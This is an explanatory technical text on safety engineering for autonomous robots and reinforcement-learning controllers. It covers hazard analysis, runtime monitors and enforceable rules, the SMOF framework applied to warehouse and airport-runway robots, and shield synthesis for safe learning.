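### What the search cannot find

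An exhaustive search covers every sequence of events in its model, including orders that no analyst would think of, but it can't find sequences that the model leaves out. The warehouse robot's restart illustrates this limit. Suppose a model includes the arm's real position, the planner's stored value for that position, and whether the platform is moving fast, but omits the interlock. The planner extends the arm only at low speed and drives fast only if the stored value is "folded". The model has eight states, and a search proves that the robot never drives fast with its arm out.

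If the model also includes a power dip that stops the platform and resets the stored value to "folded", the search immediately returns a trace of three events, in which the arm extends, the power dips and the platform drives fast. The earlier proof was correct, but only for a robot whose power never fails. An analyst using STPA could find the restart by asking how the stored value might come to differ from the real one, a question that no search would have prompted.

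Simulators have the same limits. The ACAS X simulator modelled perfect sensors and pilots who always followed instructions, so it could not reveal collisions caused by radar errors or ignored instructions. It also left out the early traffic alerts that make pilots aware of each other, which probably made sudden manoeuvres seem more likely than they are.

People also specify the prohibited states, so a search can prove that the robot always obeys a rule even though the rule defines "folded" incorrectly.

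## Turning hazards into design constraints and runtime rules

A hazard analysis or a model search gives engineers a list of states to avoid and some of the paths by which the system could reach them. For each state, they must decide whether to remove the path by design, limit what the controller can command, or watch the running system and intervene.

| Treatment | Warehouse robot | Advantage | Drawback |
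|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the path | A latch holds the arm down while the wheels turn quickly | Needs no decision at the moment of danger | Adds a part that can break, or costs the robot an ability for good |
| Limit the controller | The planner can't issue "extend" above 0.8 m/s | Cheap, and the planner can plan around the limit | Fails if the planner has the wrong speed or arm position |
| Watch and intervene | A separate monitor locks the arm or brakes | Works whatever the reason for the bad command | Needs reliable sensors and enough time to act |

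It makes sense to consider the treatments in this order, because a path that has been removed can no longer lead to the hazard. But a motor too weak for fast travel slows the robot on every trip, even with the arm folded, whereas a monitor restricts the robot only when it is close to danger.

Masson describes these decisions for a robot from the French company Sterela that drives along airport runways at night and measures the brightness of the lamps. A HAZOP study of its tasks generated 1,623 possible deviations. The analysts gave 97 of them a severity above zero, and these reduced to ten hazards. Operating rules for the staff address five of the hazards. One rule, for example, requires the control tower to confirm which runway the robot will check. The robot's mechanical structure has to prevent a sixth hazard, debris left on the runway. The other four were assigned to a monitor: excessive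 speed, a robot that nobody can clear off the runway, entry into a prohibited zone, and collisions.

The treatment chosen for a hazard can change the rule the monitor enforces. If an aircraft needs to make an emergency landing, the robot must leave the runway. The original plan was for it to drive away by itself, but Sterela would then have had to certify the navigation, battery, sensors and motors, and the robot might stop halfway because it can't measure its battery charge precisely. Masson's team proposed that an operator fetch the robot instead. The operator can't see it in the dark and needs it to report its position, so the monitor's rule became that the robot must not move while its communication link is down.

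Engineers must also decide where to put a monitor. Schirmer (2025), in *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, explains that a monitor on the robot's own computer can read internal data, such as the processor load, and shares the robot's clock. A monitor on a separate computer keeps working when the robot's computer fails, but it has access to less data and has to synchronise it. In the warehouse robot, a power dip restarts the planner and the interlock together, so the separate computer would also need its own power supply.

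### From a written rule to an automaton

Engineers often write rules about the order of events in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. The STPA of the warehouse robot produced the rule that, after a restart, the planner must not command "drive fast" until a new reading shows the arm folded. In temporal logic this is:

G (restart → (¬fast W folded))

G means "at every step", and ¬ means "not". The part in the inner brackets means that no "drive fast" command may come until a "folded" reading arrives, and none at all if the reading never arrives.

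A monitor for this rule has to remember only whether a "folded" reading has arrived since the last restart. Its automaton therefore has two states, "unknown" and "confirmed":

| Current state | "Folded" reading | Restart | "Drive fast" | Any other event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | go to confirmed | stay | no arrow | stay |
| Confirmed | stay | go to unknown | stay | stay |

Switching the robot on counts as a restart, so the automaton begins in "unknown". This choice also helps if the monitor itself restarts, because it loses its memory but begins again in the correct state. The following trace contains the accident sequence that the STPA found:

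| Step | Event | State afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Folded" reading | confirmed | allow |
| 2 | "Drive fast" | confirmed | allow |
| 3 | "Stop" | confirmed | allow |
| 4 | "Extended" reading | confirmed | allow |
| 5 | Restart | unknown | – |
| 6 | New order arrives | unknown | – |
| 7 | "Drive fast" | no arrow | block |

The trace also shows a weakness in the rule. The arm extends at step 4, but the automaton stays in "confirmed" because the rule covers only restarts. A planner could command "drive fast" right after step 4 without violating this rule, and the robot would rely on the separate rule about speed and arm position. Engineers can fix this by replacing "restart" in the formula with "restart or extended", which sends the automaton back to "unknown" at step 4.

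They also have to define the "folded" event to exclude any message that the sensor sends just before the restart and the network delivers just afterwards. The monitor therefore needs the time when the sensor took each reading.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

A monitor that can only halt a program, the kind Schneider studied, can enforce only safety properties. It has to halt the program at a violation even if a later event could correct it, because the program might end before that event.

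Runtime mechanisms also can't enforce some safety properties, such as rules with a deadline. Basin, Jugé and colleagues explain why in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* by separating the actions a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe. For example, a mechanism can block logins to enforce a rule that forbids them for three time units after a failure. But if a rule requires a delivery within three time units after a request, the passage of time breaks it, and the mechanism can't prevent that.

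A rule is enforceable in this setting only if every violation happens at an action the mechanism can prevent, and the mechanism can compute its verdict. The restart rule meets the first condition because only the "drive fast" command can break it. The rule that the robot must stay below 1.0 metre per second with its arm extended doesn't meet it as written, because the platform's speed can creep up to the limit and a monitor can't veto a physical speed. The monitor can only brake early enough to prevent the violation, so the robot needs a margin below the limit. Supervisory control theory makes the same distinction between events that a supervisor can and can't disable.

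If a finite automaton can describe a rule, a program can decide whether the rule is enforceable and, if it is, build the mechanism to enforce it. Basin and colleagues show that this decision can require a great deal of computation. For rules that need the more expressive context-free grammars, no program can decide enforceability in every case.

Monitors can enforce more rules if they can do more than halt a program. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studied monitors that can also suppress a single action and let the program continue, or insert actions of their own. For example, a rule might require a seller to eventually deliver after charging a customer. A halting monitor can't enforce this rule, but an edit automaton can suppress the charge and insert it only after the goods go out, so the customer never pays for goods that aren't sent.

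This works because a late charge harms nobody, but a robot can't hold back a steering command until the outcome is clear. In *Runtime Consultants*, Fisman and Sudit (2025) note that buffering and delaying actions are often infeasible in systems that continuously react to their surroundings.

Enforcing a duty to do something in the future requires prediction. If the robot must leave an escape route within 30 seconds of an alarm, the guard must intervene early enough for the robot to get out in time, so it has to predict how long that will take. According to Fisman and Sudit, guards with prediction can enforce some "eventually" rules, but only if they have partial knowledge of what the system can do. They propose a "consultant" that recommends the next action and adjusts if the system ignores the advice, as a car's navigation does after a missed turn. The consultant needs no model of the system,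 but it can't guarantee that the system will follow its recommendations.

*Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) uses prediction to suppress, delay and insert commands in a car's cruise control. In its example, a car travels at 10 metres per second, 95 metres behind another moving at a steady 50 kilometres per hour. The gap must stay above 10 metres, but a faulty controller keeps accelerating until the car breaks this rule.

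With the guard in place, the controller first commands acceleration after one second, and the guard delays the command by 0.29 seconds, until the gap has grown to 100 metres. At 5.22 seconds the gap has shrunk to 100 metres again, and the guard inserts a command to hold the speed because the controller sends nothing. The guard suppresses another command to accelerate at 9 seconds and inserts one to slow down at 10.67 seconds. The car never comes too close. The guard's model is cautious, since it forbids acceleration at gaps under 100 metres to enforce a minimum gap of 10 metres. The prediction also assumes that the car ahead keeps its speed, so if that car brakes hard, the prediction will be wrong until the next measurement.

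### What a monitor cannot tell apart

Even a rule that passes these tests is unenforceable if the monitor can't see what it depends on. Let obs(σ) be everything the monitor has observed by the end of a trace σ. Suppose that two traces σ and τ look the same, so that

obs(σ) = obs(τ),

but the rule requires the monitor to block the next action after σ and allow it after τ. Then no exact monitor exists, meaning one that blocks every violation and nothing else. The proof takes one line. The monitor's decision depends only on what it has observed, so it decides the same way in both cases and is wrong in one of them. A faster computer or a cleverer program doesn't help.

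Sterela's robot had this problem. To measure a lamp, it has to drive so close that the lamp passes under a sensor mounted on an arm at its side, but it must stop if a person is in the same place. The robot originally had two laser scanners near the ground, which could detect an object but not its height. A monitor using only these scanners could not tell a lamp from a person, so it would have to either stop the robot for both, which would make measuring lamps impossible, or stop it for neither.

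The designers added a third scanner, higher up on the arm. If the low scanner detects something and the high one doesn't, the obstacle is low enough to pass under the arm. In areas the high scanner doesn't cover, the monitor treats every obstacle as a possible person. This barely limits the robot, because it doesn't need to drive close to anything there.

The rule is about people, though, and the new scanner measures height, so a person lying flat might still look like a lamp. Masson mentions a security robot that failed to detect a fallen toddler at a Silicon Valley shopping centre in 2016 and drove into him. Sterela's monitor also treats low obstacles as stationary, because otherwise no safe strategy would let the robot approach a lamp.

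### Working out the warehouse robot's rules

SMOF, the framework from the French laboratory LAAS, turns each rule into a set of interventions. Engineers describe the variables the monitor can observe and the interventions it can make. A program then tries different ways of assigning interventions to warning states, and a model checker tests whether each assignment keeps the system out of the prohibited states and leaves the other states reachable.

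The warehouse robot example is small enough to work through by hand. Speed level 0 is below the threshold of 0.8 metres per second, level 1 is inside the margin from 0.8 up to 1.0, and level 2 is 1.0 or more. In one step, the speed can change by at most one level, and the arm can also fold or extend.

| State | Speeds possible after one step | Kind of state |
|---|---|---|
| Folded, speed 0 | 0 or 1 | safe |
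| Extended, speed 0 | 0 or 1 | safe |
| Folded, speed 1 | 0, 1 or 2 | warning |
| Extended, speed 1 | 0, 1 or 2 | warning |
| Folded, speed 2 | 1 or 2 | warning |
| Extended, speed 2 | – | prohibited |

The monitor can intervene in two ways. It can lock the arm in the folded position, but only if the arm is already folded. It can also brake to stop the speed from rising to the next level, but this works only if it starts braking as soon as the speed crosses from 0 to 1, because the margin leaves just enough time.

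In "extended, speed 1", the monitor must brake, because the arm is already out and locking it would not help. In "folded, speed 2", the monitor must lock the arm, because even if it braked, the arm could extend during the next step and the speed could still be at level 2 afterwards. In "folded, speed 1", either intervention keeps the robot safe. If the monitor locks the arm, the speed may rise but the arm stays folded. If it brakes, the robot at worst moves to "extended, speed 1", where the monitor keeps braking.

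| Warning state | Lock whenever folded | Brake at speed 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Extended, speed 1 | brake | brake |
| Folded, speed 1 | lock the arm | brake |
| Folded, speed 2 | lock the arm | never reached |
| Prohibited state reachable? | no | no |
| Fast travel reachable? | yes | no |

The robot's usefulness therefore depends on what the monitor does in "folded, speed 1". If the monitor brakes there, the robot can never reach speed 2, even with its arm folded. If the monitor locks the arm instead, the robot can speed up, slow down, stop and extend the arm again, so it can get from any of the five remaining states to any other. Locking the arm also means the brakes always engage in time. The arm can't extend at speed 1 or 2, so the robot can enter "extended, speed 1" only from speed 0.

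Masson, Machin and colleagues (2016), in *Safety MOnitoring Framework (SMOF)*, give a different strategy for this robot, but it appears not to satisfy their own model. It brakes in the two folded warning states and locks the arm in "extended, speed 1". In the model, the lock works only on a folded arm, so nothing stops the robot from speeding up with its arm extended. Swapping the two interventions gives exactly the strategy derived above, which also appears in Masson's later thesis, so the error is probably in the slide and not in the method. The same error in a real monitor's code would disable the protection in the one state that needs the brakes, so engineers should check the installed rules as well as the rules the tool produced.

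### How much permissiveness to ask for

SMOF normally requires that every permitted state remain reachable from every other, which Masson calls universal permissiveness. Sterela's rule about prohibited zones can't meet this requirement because the monitor's only intervention is a full stop, which leaves the robot at the edge of the zone until somebody moves it. SMOF finds this strategy only under a weaker requirement, simple permissiveness, which requires only that each permitted state be reachable from the start. Masson warns that the weaker requirement hides how much the robot loses, because a monitor can satisfy it whether an intervention makes one state unreachable or leaves the robot stuck for good.

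The strong requirement can also be stricter than necessary. Masson notes that the factory robot might not need to travel fast to carry its boxes. Braking at speed 1 would then be enough, and the company would save the cost of a highly reliable arm lock. Her thesis extends SMOF so that engineers can list the functions the robot needs and require only those.

When SMOF finds no strategy, engineers can add a sensor, add an intervention, or relax either the safety rule or the demand for permissiveness. The two projects used all of these options. The factory robot's hazard analysis had 100 lines with a severity above zero, from which Masson and her colleagues extracted the 13 rules. One line described the arm moving without regard to whether the box was level, so that parts fell on somebody. This led to the rule that the robot must not tilt a gripped box beyond a certain angle. The monitor could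 stop the arm from turning but had no control over the gripper, so it couldn't prevent the robot from grasping a box with the gripper already tilted. The team therefore narrowed the rule to the area outside the storage zone.

SMOF can also fail to find a strategy when the model is too large. A simple model of Sterela's collision rule, with a single point-sized obstacle, had 16 warning states, and SMOF found a strategy. A more realistic model with several obstacles had 94 warning states. The thorough search didn't finish in a realistic time, and a faster one ended after four minutes without a result. The engineers then wrote the strategy by hand, following the simple model. The robot stops when a tall obstacle comes near, and it can't turn towards a low obstacle close to its sensor arm. The model checker was able to confirm that these rules are safe and universally permissive, because checking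 one strategy is much easier than searching through all of them.

This robot is also in a warning state whenever it is working, because a lamp under its arm is always one step from a collision. The monitor therefore limits the steering throughout each measurement.

### Monitors from STPA and from fault trees

SMOF starts from prohibited states, but engineers can also derive monitors from the causes that a hazard analysis finds. Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2022) do this for a car's emergency braking system in *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection*. They start from the system's unsafe control actions and sort the causes by where they arise. Data monitors check for bad sensor readings, network monitors for late or corrupted messages, and functional monitors for a controller whose output doesn't fit its input. They tested the monitors by injecting faults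 in a simulated car.

The same classification applies to the warehouse robot's scenarios. A data monitor would detect that no arm reading has arrived since the restart, and a network monitor would detect that the order to slow down is 0.6 seconds late. A functional monitor would detect that the planner is about to extend the arm at a measured 1.1 metres per second. The first two can raise the alarm before the planner gives an unsafe command, which leaves more time to respond, but they work only if the analysts have found those causes. A monitor that watches only speed and arm position also works for causes the analysts missed, so the robot needs it even if it has the other two.

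*Extending Attack-Fault Trees with Runtime Verification* (Cardoso, Ferrando and Fisher, 2022) starts with a fault tree that also includes attacks. Its example is a simulated rover that inspects a nuclear facility and must not suffer radiation damage. The developers remove the branches they don't need to watch and attach an observable event to every remaining node below the top event. The gates then translate directly into event patterns. An OR gate becomes any of the events, an AND gate becomes all of them in any order, and a sequential AND gate becomes all of them in a fixed order.

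One basic event in the warehouse robot's fault tree is that the interlock's arm sensor wrongly reads "folded". A monitor that has only this sensor can't distinguish that event from a folded arm, so the designers have nothing to attach to the node unless they add a second sensor to compare with the first.

A monitor that translates the hazard literally also warns too late. The robot enters the prohibited state when the planner gives a bad command and the brake controller has failed, so a monitor that triggers only on both events reports the accident as it happens. A more useful monitor would slow the robot down as soon as the brake controller fails, before any bad command arrives. Cardoso and colleagues cover only detection, not responses such as slowing down.

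Events at runtime can't show whether an attack or a fault caused them. A frozen arm reading, for example, may come from a dead sensor or a forged message. The difference doesn't matter at that moment if the robot should stop in both cases, but it does if the robot should switch to a backup sensor after a fault and trust nothing on the network after an attack.

### When two sound rules conflict

Engineers usually derive rules one hazard at a time. Monitors that can only halt the system are easy to combine. As Schneider notes, several such monitors together enforce all their rules, because two bans never require opposite actions. At worst, the combined bans rule out every action.

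Rules that require an action can contradict each other. Masson gives the example of a self-driving car that must brake when it is too close to the car in front and speed up when the car behind is too close. Suppose the first rule applies below 20 metres and the second below 10 (illustrative numbers). With 15 metres in front and 8 behind, the monitor has to brake and accelerate at the same time. Checking each rule separately would not reveal the conflict.

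SMOF looks for such conflicts by joining the models of all the rules. The rules may divide the same variable differently. Sterela's speed rule distinguishes three ranges of speed, while the collision rule distinguishes only standing still from moving, so the joint model uses four ranges that fit both. Engineers list the pairs of interventions that must never happen together, and the model checker looks for a reachable state that triggers such a pair:

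AG ¬(brake ∧ accelerate)

AG means "in every state that any run can reach". The model checker then tests permissiveness again, because one rule's intervention can block access to states that another rule left reachable. Sterela's four rules passed both checks.

The checker can detect obvious contradictions by itself, such as raising and lowering the same variable, but it needs the engineers' list to find less obvious ones. For example, stopping the platform and swinging the arm in may each be harmless, but together they could tip over a loaded robot, and a model that leaves out the robot's weight would not show this.

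When the check finds a conflict, the engineers must decide what the system should do. For the car, they could give the front gap priority, because the driver behind can also brake. They could add a third action, such as changing lanes if the next lane is free. Or they could treat the squeezed position as a state to avoid, so that the car acts earlier, while it still has room on both sides. Other drivers can still close both gaps faster than the car can respond, so the engineers would need a priority for that case even with the last option.

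## Shields for systems that choose among discrete actions

While the cart moves, a shield checks each action against the results of the backward search before the cart carries it out. Shields are especially useful for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, because these controllers have to try actions, including bad ones, to learn how good each action is. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) shows how to combine the two so that the shield intervenes only when safety requires it and the learner otherwise explores freely.

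### From a rule to a list of permitted actions

Shield synthesis, the automatic computation of a shield, starts with two automata. One expresses the safety rule. Checking the cart's rule, "never crash", requires no memory of earlier events, so its automaton needs only one ordinary state and an error state. The other is a coarse model of the surroundings, which lists what can happen after each action. It needs no probabilities or rewards. It must include every event that can happen, though it may also include some that never do.

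A program combines the two automata into a game whose states are pairs of states, one from each automaton. The controller plays against the environment, which represents everything the controller cannot control. In each turn the environment moves first (for example, a person walks through a doorway), and then the controller picks an action. The controller loses if the rule's automaton ever reaches its error state.

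The program solves the game with the backward search. The states that remain, which are neither prohibited nor doomed, form the winning region W. From any state in W, the controller can avoid a violation for ever, whatever the environment does. If x is the current state, w the environment's move and f(x, w, a) the state that follows action a, the shield permits these actions:

permitted(x, w) = { a : f(x, w, a) ∈ W }

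For the cart on a track without a doorway, the whole shield fits into a small table:

| New speed | Free cells needed before the move |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 |

At speed 3, the cart needs six cells because it covers three in this step, then two and one as it brakes. At speed 2 with four cells left, accelerating would take the cart to speed 3 with one free cell, which is a doomed state, so the shield blocks it. Holding speed 2 needs only three cells, so the shield allows it. The cart then has two cells left and can still stop. A cautious driver might brake here, but the shield leaves that choice to the controller.

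If the model includes the doorway from the earlier example, where a person may step out, speed 2 with two free cells becomes a doomed state. A shield computed from that model therefore permits only braking.

Rules about the order of events need a larger automaton. Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while a valve is open, and flows out at up to 1 litre per second. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The game has 602 states, which fits a hundred water levels combined with six valve histories (open or closed, for one, two or at least three seconds), plus one state each for a broken rule and a broken model.

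The resulting shield prevents the controller from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once open, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds, and at 94 litres the inflow during that time could add 6 litres and fill the tank. The program derived the 93-litre threshold, which was not written into the rule, from the flow rates and the three-second limit.

### Before or after the learner's choice

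A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of permitted actions before it chooses. At speed 2 with four cells left, for example, the list contains "hold" and "brake". A post-posed shield checks the action after the learner chooses it, passing it on if it is safe and replacing it otherwise.

With a preemptive shield, the learner faces an ordinary learning problem in which some actions are unavailable. Many learning algorithms are proven to converge on the best policy (a rule for choosing actions) in any Markov decision process, a model with random steps and rewards. The proof still holds with the shield, but the learner converges on the best policy that the shield permits. The learner must also observe the shield's state if the safety rule depends on history. Otherwise, the tank's valve would be locked at one moment and free at another with the same water level, and nothing the controller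 observes would explain the difference.

A post-posed shield also works with a finished controller that nobody can retrain, and the controller needs no information about the shield. If the shield is used during training, the designers have to decide what the learner should record when the shield overrules it. Suppose the learner chooses "accelerate", the shield substitutes "hold", and the cart earns a reward. The learner could record a punishment for accelerating, which discourages the action but doesn't guarantee that the final policy never chooses it. Or it could credit accelerating with the reward that holding earned, and so learn that accelerating towards the wall is rewarded. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that, with either method, the shield has to stay on after training.

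For post-posed shields, the proof of convergence also requires that the shield always replace the same proposal in the same state with either a fixed action or one chosen with fixed probabilities. Otherwise, the effect of proposing that action could change while the system is learning.

The learner can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield selects the first safe one. This gives the learner more influence over which action is taken. It also speeds up learning, because the learner can update its estimates for every rejected action as well as the one carried out.

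### The first experiments

The experiments in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* used small simulated tasks. Computing each shield took two seconds or less on an ordinary desktop computer of the time, in the cases where the paper reports a figure.

| Task | Rule | Time to compute shield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9 × 9 grid with four bombs | No collisions, and no more than two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 s | Only unshielded learners broke the rule |
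| Robot on a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent | No collisions | 0.6 s | Only unshielded learners broke the rule |
| Car driving round a block | No contact with a wall | 2 s | Unshielded car still crashed at the end of training, shielded car never did |
| Submarine in the Atari game Seaquest | Surface before the oxygen runs out, but not early without rescued divers | not given | Same performance, no violations with the shield |
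| Water tank | Rules described above | under 1 s | Both learners found the best policy, the shielded one sooner |

On the smaller grid, the unshielded learner with a large penalty for unsafe actions never reached the highest reward, so the penalty did not replace the shield. On the larger grid, the only version that found the best path ranked three actions and received no punishment for rejected ones. Versions that submitted one action at a time, or that received punishments, learned a worse route.

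These results show that a shield does not have to slow learning down, but the shields relied on unusually good information. In the grid tasks, the program computed the shields from an exact model. In Seaquest, the learner saw only the picture on the screen, while the shield read the depth, oxygen and number of divers directly from the simulator. A real vehicle would need sensors to measure such quantities, which could be wrong.

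### A guarantee about the model

If the surroundings ever do something that the model rules out, the game counts as won for the controller, whatever happens next. Alshiekh and colleagues need this convention because no shield could prepare for every imaginable event. The proof therefore guarantees that the system follows the rule only until the surroundings first depart from the model.

Suppose the floor is wet and one brake command has no effect. At speed 2 with four cells left, the shield allows the cart to hold its speed, which leaves two cells. The shield then permits only braking, but the brake has no effect and the cart moves two more cells. It is now at speed 2 with no free cells, so a crash is certain. Each of the shield's decisions was correct for a dry floor. A monitor could detect that the speed didn't fall as predicted, but by then the cart is already in a doomed state.

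Designers can add the wet floor to the model by letting the environment cancel a brake command. If the environment can cancel one command per trip, the shield only has to keep a larger distance. If it can cancel any number, it can force a crash as soon as the cart moves, so the shield will never let the cart start. Neither version of the game models the occasional failures of real brakes well.

### When every action carries some risk

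Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, put probabilities into the model. For each action, a model checker calculates the risk, meaning the probability that the system will eventually reach a prohibited state if it takes this action now and behaves as safely as possible afterwards. The shield permits action a if

δ × risk(a) ≤ lowest risk of any available action,

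where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strict the shield is. With δ = 1, it permits only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it permits everything. With δ = 0.5, it permits actions with up to twice the lowest risk. The risks in this example are illustrative:

| Action | Risk in a quiet aisle | Permitted? | Risk in a busy aisle | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.010 | yes | 0.20 | yes |
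| Hold speed | 0.015 | yes | 0.30 | yes |
| Accelerate | 0.040 | no | 0.50 | no |

A relative limit always leaves at least one action available, whereas an absolute limit of 0.02 would forbid all three in the busy aisle. But the relative limit lets the cart hold its speed there with a 30 per cent chance of an accident, although braking would reduce that to 20 per cent. It is also oddly strict when a perfectly safe action exists, because the lowest risk is then zero and, for any δ above zero, the shield blocks every action that carries any risk.

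Small permitted risks can also add up. Suppose a cart passes 50 doorways on a trip, with a collision risk of 0.001 at each if it goes slowly and 0.002 if it goes fast, and δ is 0.9. At the first doorway, the risk for the whole trip is about 4.9 per cent if the cart goes slowly throughout and 5.0 per cent if it goes fast only at this doorway. The difference is small, so the shield permits the higher speed. It does so at 42 of the 50 doorways, because it calculates the risk each time as if the cart will go slowly at all later doorways. A cart that goes fast whenever the shield permits it has a total risk of about 9 per cent.

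Jansen and colleagues tried their shield on Pac-Man and on service robots in a warehouse. They report that agents with the shield committed fewer violations, performed better and learned in orders of magnitude fewer episodes than agents without it. This supports using the shield as an aid to training, but fewer violations is a weaker result than a stated limit on total risk.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides such a limit. It proves that every memoryless policy (one that depends only on the current state) inside its shield keeps the risk of the whole run below a chosen value. The best of these policies also earns close to the highest reward possible under that limit. With a limit of 6 per cent, the cart could pass 11 of the 50 doorways fast.

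That proof needs a model from which to calculate the risks. *ProSh* (2025) uses learned estimates of risk instead and gives each run an allowance of risk to spend. The guarantee then depends on the estimates. If d is the permitted cost, Δ the largest error in the estimates, and γ a discount factor slightly below 1 that gives later costs less weight, the cost of a shielded policy is at most

d + 2Δ + Δ / (1 − γ)

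With d = 0.05, γ = 0.99 and an error of only 0.001, the bound is 0.152, about three times the permitted cost. The actual cost may be much lower, but the proof doesn't guarantee that. Designers who know roughly how large the error is can compensate by starting with a smaller allowance.

Two papers from 2026 use ranges of probabilities when there are too few data to estimate exact ones. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with learners that have only recorded data and can't try anything new. Its shield uses the worst probability in each range, so a risk estimated at between 0.002 and 0.03 counts as 0.03. The theory assumes that some action always meets the safety limit. When none does in practice, the shield permits the actions closest to the limit.

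*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a shield that looks only a fixed number of steps ahead. The shield permits an action if the system can then stay safe for those steps with at least a chosen probability. A run can still reach a state where no action meets this threshold. The shield then permits any action nearly as safe as the safest one available, so in the most dangerous states the limit is relative rather than absolute.

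### Imperfect sensors and numerical rules

The shields above are given the system's exact state. Suppose instead that the cart's distance sensor can report only "five or six cells". At speed 2, accelerating is safe with six free cells but leads to a doomed state with five, so the shield must block it. A shield with such a sensor keeps a list of every state that fits the sensor's readings and permits an action only if it is safe in all of them.

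Sometimes no action is safe in every state the system might be in. A robot may know that an obstacle is just ahead on its left or its right, but not on which side. It could turn away safely if it knew which, but no single turn is safe in both cases. The search must therefore run over sets of states instead of single states, and a model with n states has 2ⁿ sets. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) cites earlier work that built shields for partial observation and for readings that arrive late.

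Classical shields handle only yes-or-no signals, so designers must first divide a quantity such as speed into ranges. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) allows arithmetic in the rule itself. The method replaces each comparison, such as "x < 10", with a yes-or-no variable and adds a formula specifying which combinations of values are possible. An existing tool solves the resulting game, and a solver then finds numbers that match the variables' values.

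In one example, the environment supplies a whole number x at each step and the controller outputs y. If x is below 10, the next y must be above 9. If x is at least 10, y must not exceed x. Suppose x is first 5 and then 10. At the second step, y must be above 9 and at most 10, which leaves only 10. The controller proposes 11, so the shield changes it to 10.

When several values are safe, the shield can pick the one closest to the controller's proposal. If a robot's controller outputs 0.9 metres per second and the rule requires a speed below 0.8, the shield can slow the robot slightly instead of stopping it. For any speed below 0.8, there is another that is closer to 0.9 and still safe, so the shield accepts any safe speed within a small tolerance of 0.8.

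Rodríguez and colleagues also offer a version that needs less computation, which builds the shield from one winning strategy instead of the whole winning region. It is just as safe but overrides some harmless outputs. They claim complete safety only for fully observable systems in which people can write down every requirement.

### Speed, acceleration and jerk

A car can injure its passengers by stopping too hard, even if it hits nothing. Cano and colleagues compute shields that enforce limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), all calculated from positions. If the small cart starts from rest and speeds up at every step, it passes positions 0, 1, 3 and 6. Its speeds are the differences between successive positions (1, 2 and 3), and its accelerations are the differences between successive speeds (1 and 1).

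Calculating acceleration takes three successive positions, and calculating jerk takes four. The shield can store one fewer, because the last position is the one the proposed action would lead to. Cano and colleagues prove that in some games the shield needs all of this memory. It can require many states, since a grid with 1,000 positions has up to a million pairs of positions and a billion triples.

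Their most efficient method therefore works level by level. It first finds the positions from which the car can avoid the walls, then considers only speeds that lead to those positions. It considers accelerations last, so it can leave out cases where the car is already going too fast near a wall.

The three methods were tested on ten versions of a simulated car that moves on a two-dimensional grid, with a limit of 60 seconds each on a laptop. The simplest method, which stores the extra position, timed out on four versions, the method with the shorter memory on two, and the level-by-level method on one. On a grid with about 65,000 positions, only the level-by-level method finished, in 24 seconds, after discarding about 90 per cent of the candidates early. When the car could move faster and the limits were looser, this method could discard almost no candidates early and failed on the same grid.

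The tests measured computing time, memory and the paths of simulated cars, but not learning. Cars whose shields also limited acceleration and jerk avoided high speeds and sharp turns, and took longer to arrive. In the model, the car's position is known exactly and disturbances never exceed a fixed maximum. Cano and colleagues leave open how a shield computed for grid points affects a real car that moves continuously between those points.

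Relying on past positions also makes it dangerous to restart the shield. The shield needs three positions to calculate an acceleration, so it can't enforce a limit on acceleration until it has the third. If it restarts while the car is moving, it has no earlier positions and could permit a violent stop. As with the warehouse robot's arm, the shield should treat the car's motion as unknown until it has enough new readings.

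### Where the model comes from

Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their method, but argue that it is unavoidable because someone has to specify how the safe actions depend on the surroundings, if they do. This seems right, since a learner with no prior information would have to hit a wall to learn that walls are solid. But the model can be much simpler than the task. The shield for the simulated car needed information only about which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall.

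Other agents are harder to model than walls, so Jansen and colleagues estimate the agents' behaviour from observation. If a factory transporter turned left at a junction in 30 of 100 cases while the robot was nearby, the model gives that turn a probability of 0.3. To reduce the amount of data needed, they divide the surroundings into zones such as "near" and "far", and assume that the robot's exact position within a zone doesn't matter. The results then also apply to other floor plans.

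Simple counting assigns a probability of zero to any move that nobody has observed, such as a sudden reversal, so the shield treats that move as impossible. But after 1,000 observations without a sudden reversal, the true rate could still be about three in a thousand.

*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) takes a more cautious approach for models of a restricted mathematical form. The designers supply a small region that is already safe. The program proposes a larger region from one batch of data and tests it on another. It enlarges the shield only if the region passes. Using separate batches prevents a chance pattern in the first batch from also making the region pass the test. The designers still need another way to establish that the starting region is safe.

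The size of the model is a further obstacle, although a shield can ignore everything that affects only the reward. Suppose an inspection robot has 40 machines to visit. To plan its work, it has to track which ones it has visited, and there are 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about a trillion. The shield can ignore this record because collisions depend only on where the robot and the transporters are. In the experiments of Jansen and colleagues, this reduction made the models at least ten orders of magnitude smaller. The reduction helps less in a warehouse with ten carts that can all collide, because every cart's position matters for safety.

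Shields have also lacked convenient software, which *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives as the main reason so few reinforcement-learning projects use them. The paper presents a library that connects Tempest, a shield-synthesis program, to Gymnasium, a widely used interface for training environments. The library removes much of the programming work, but the user still has to supply the model.

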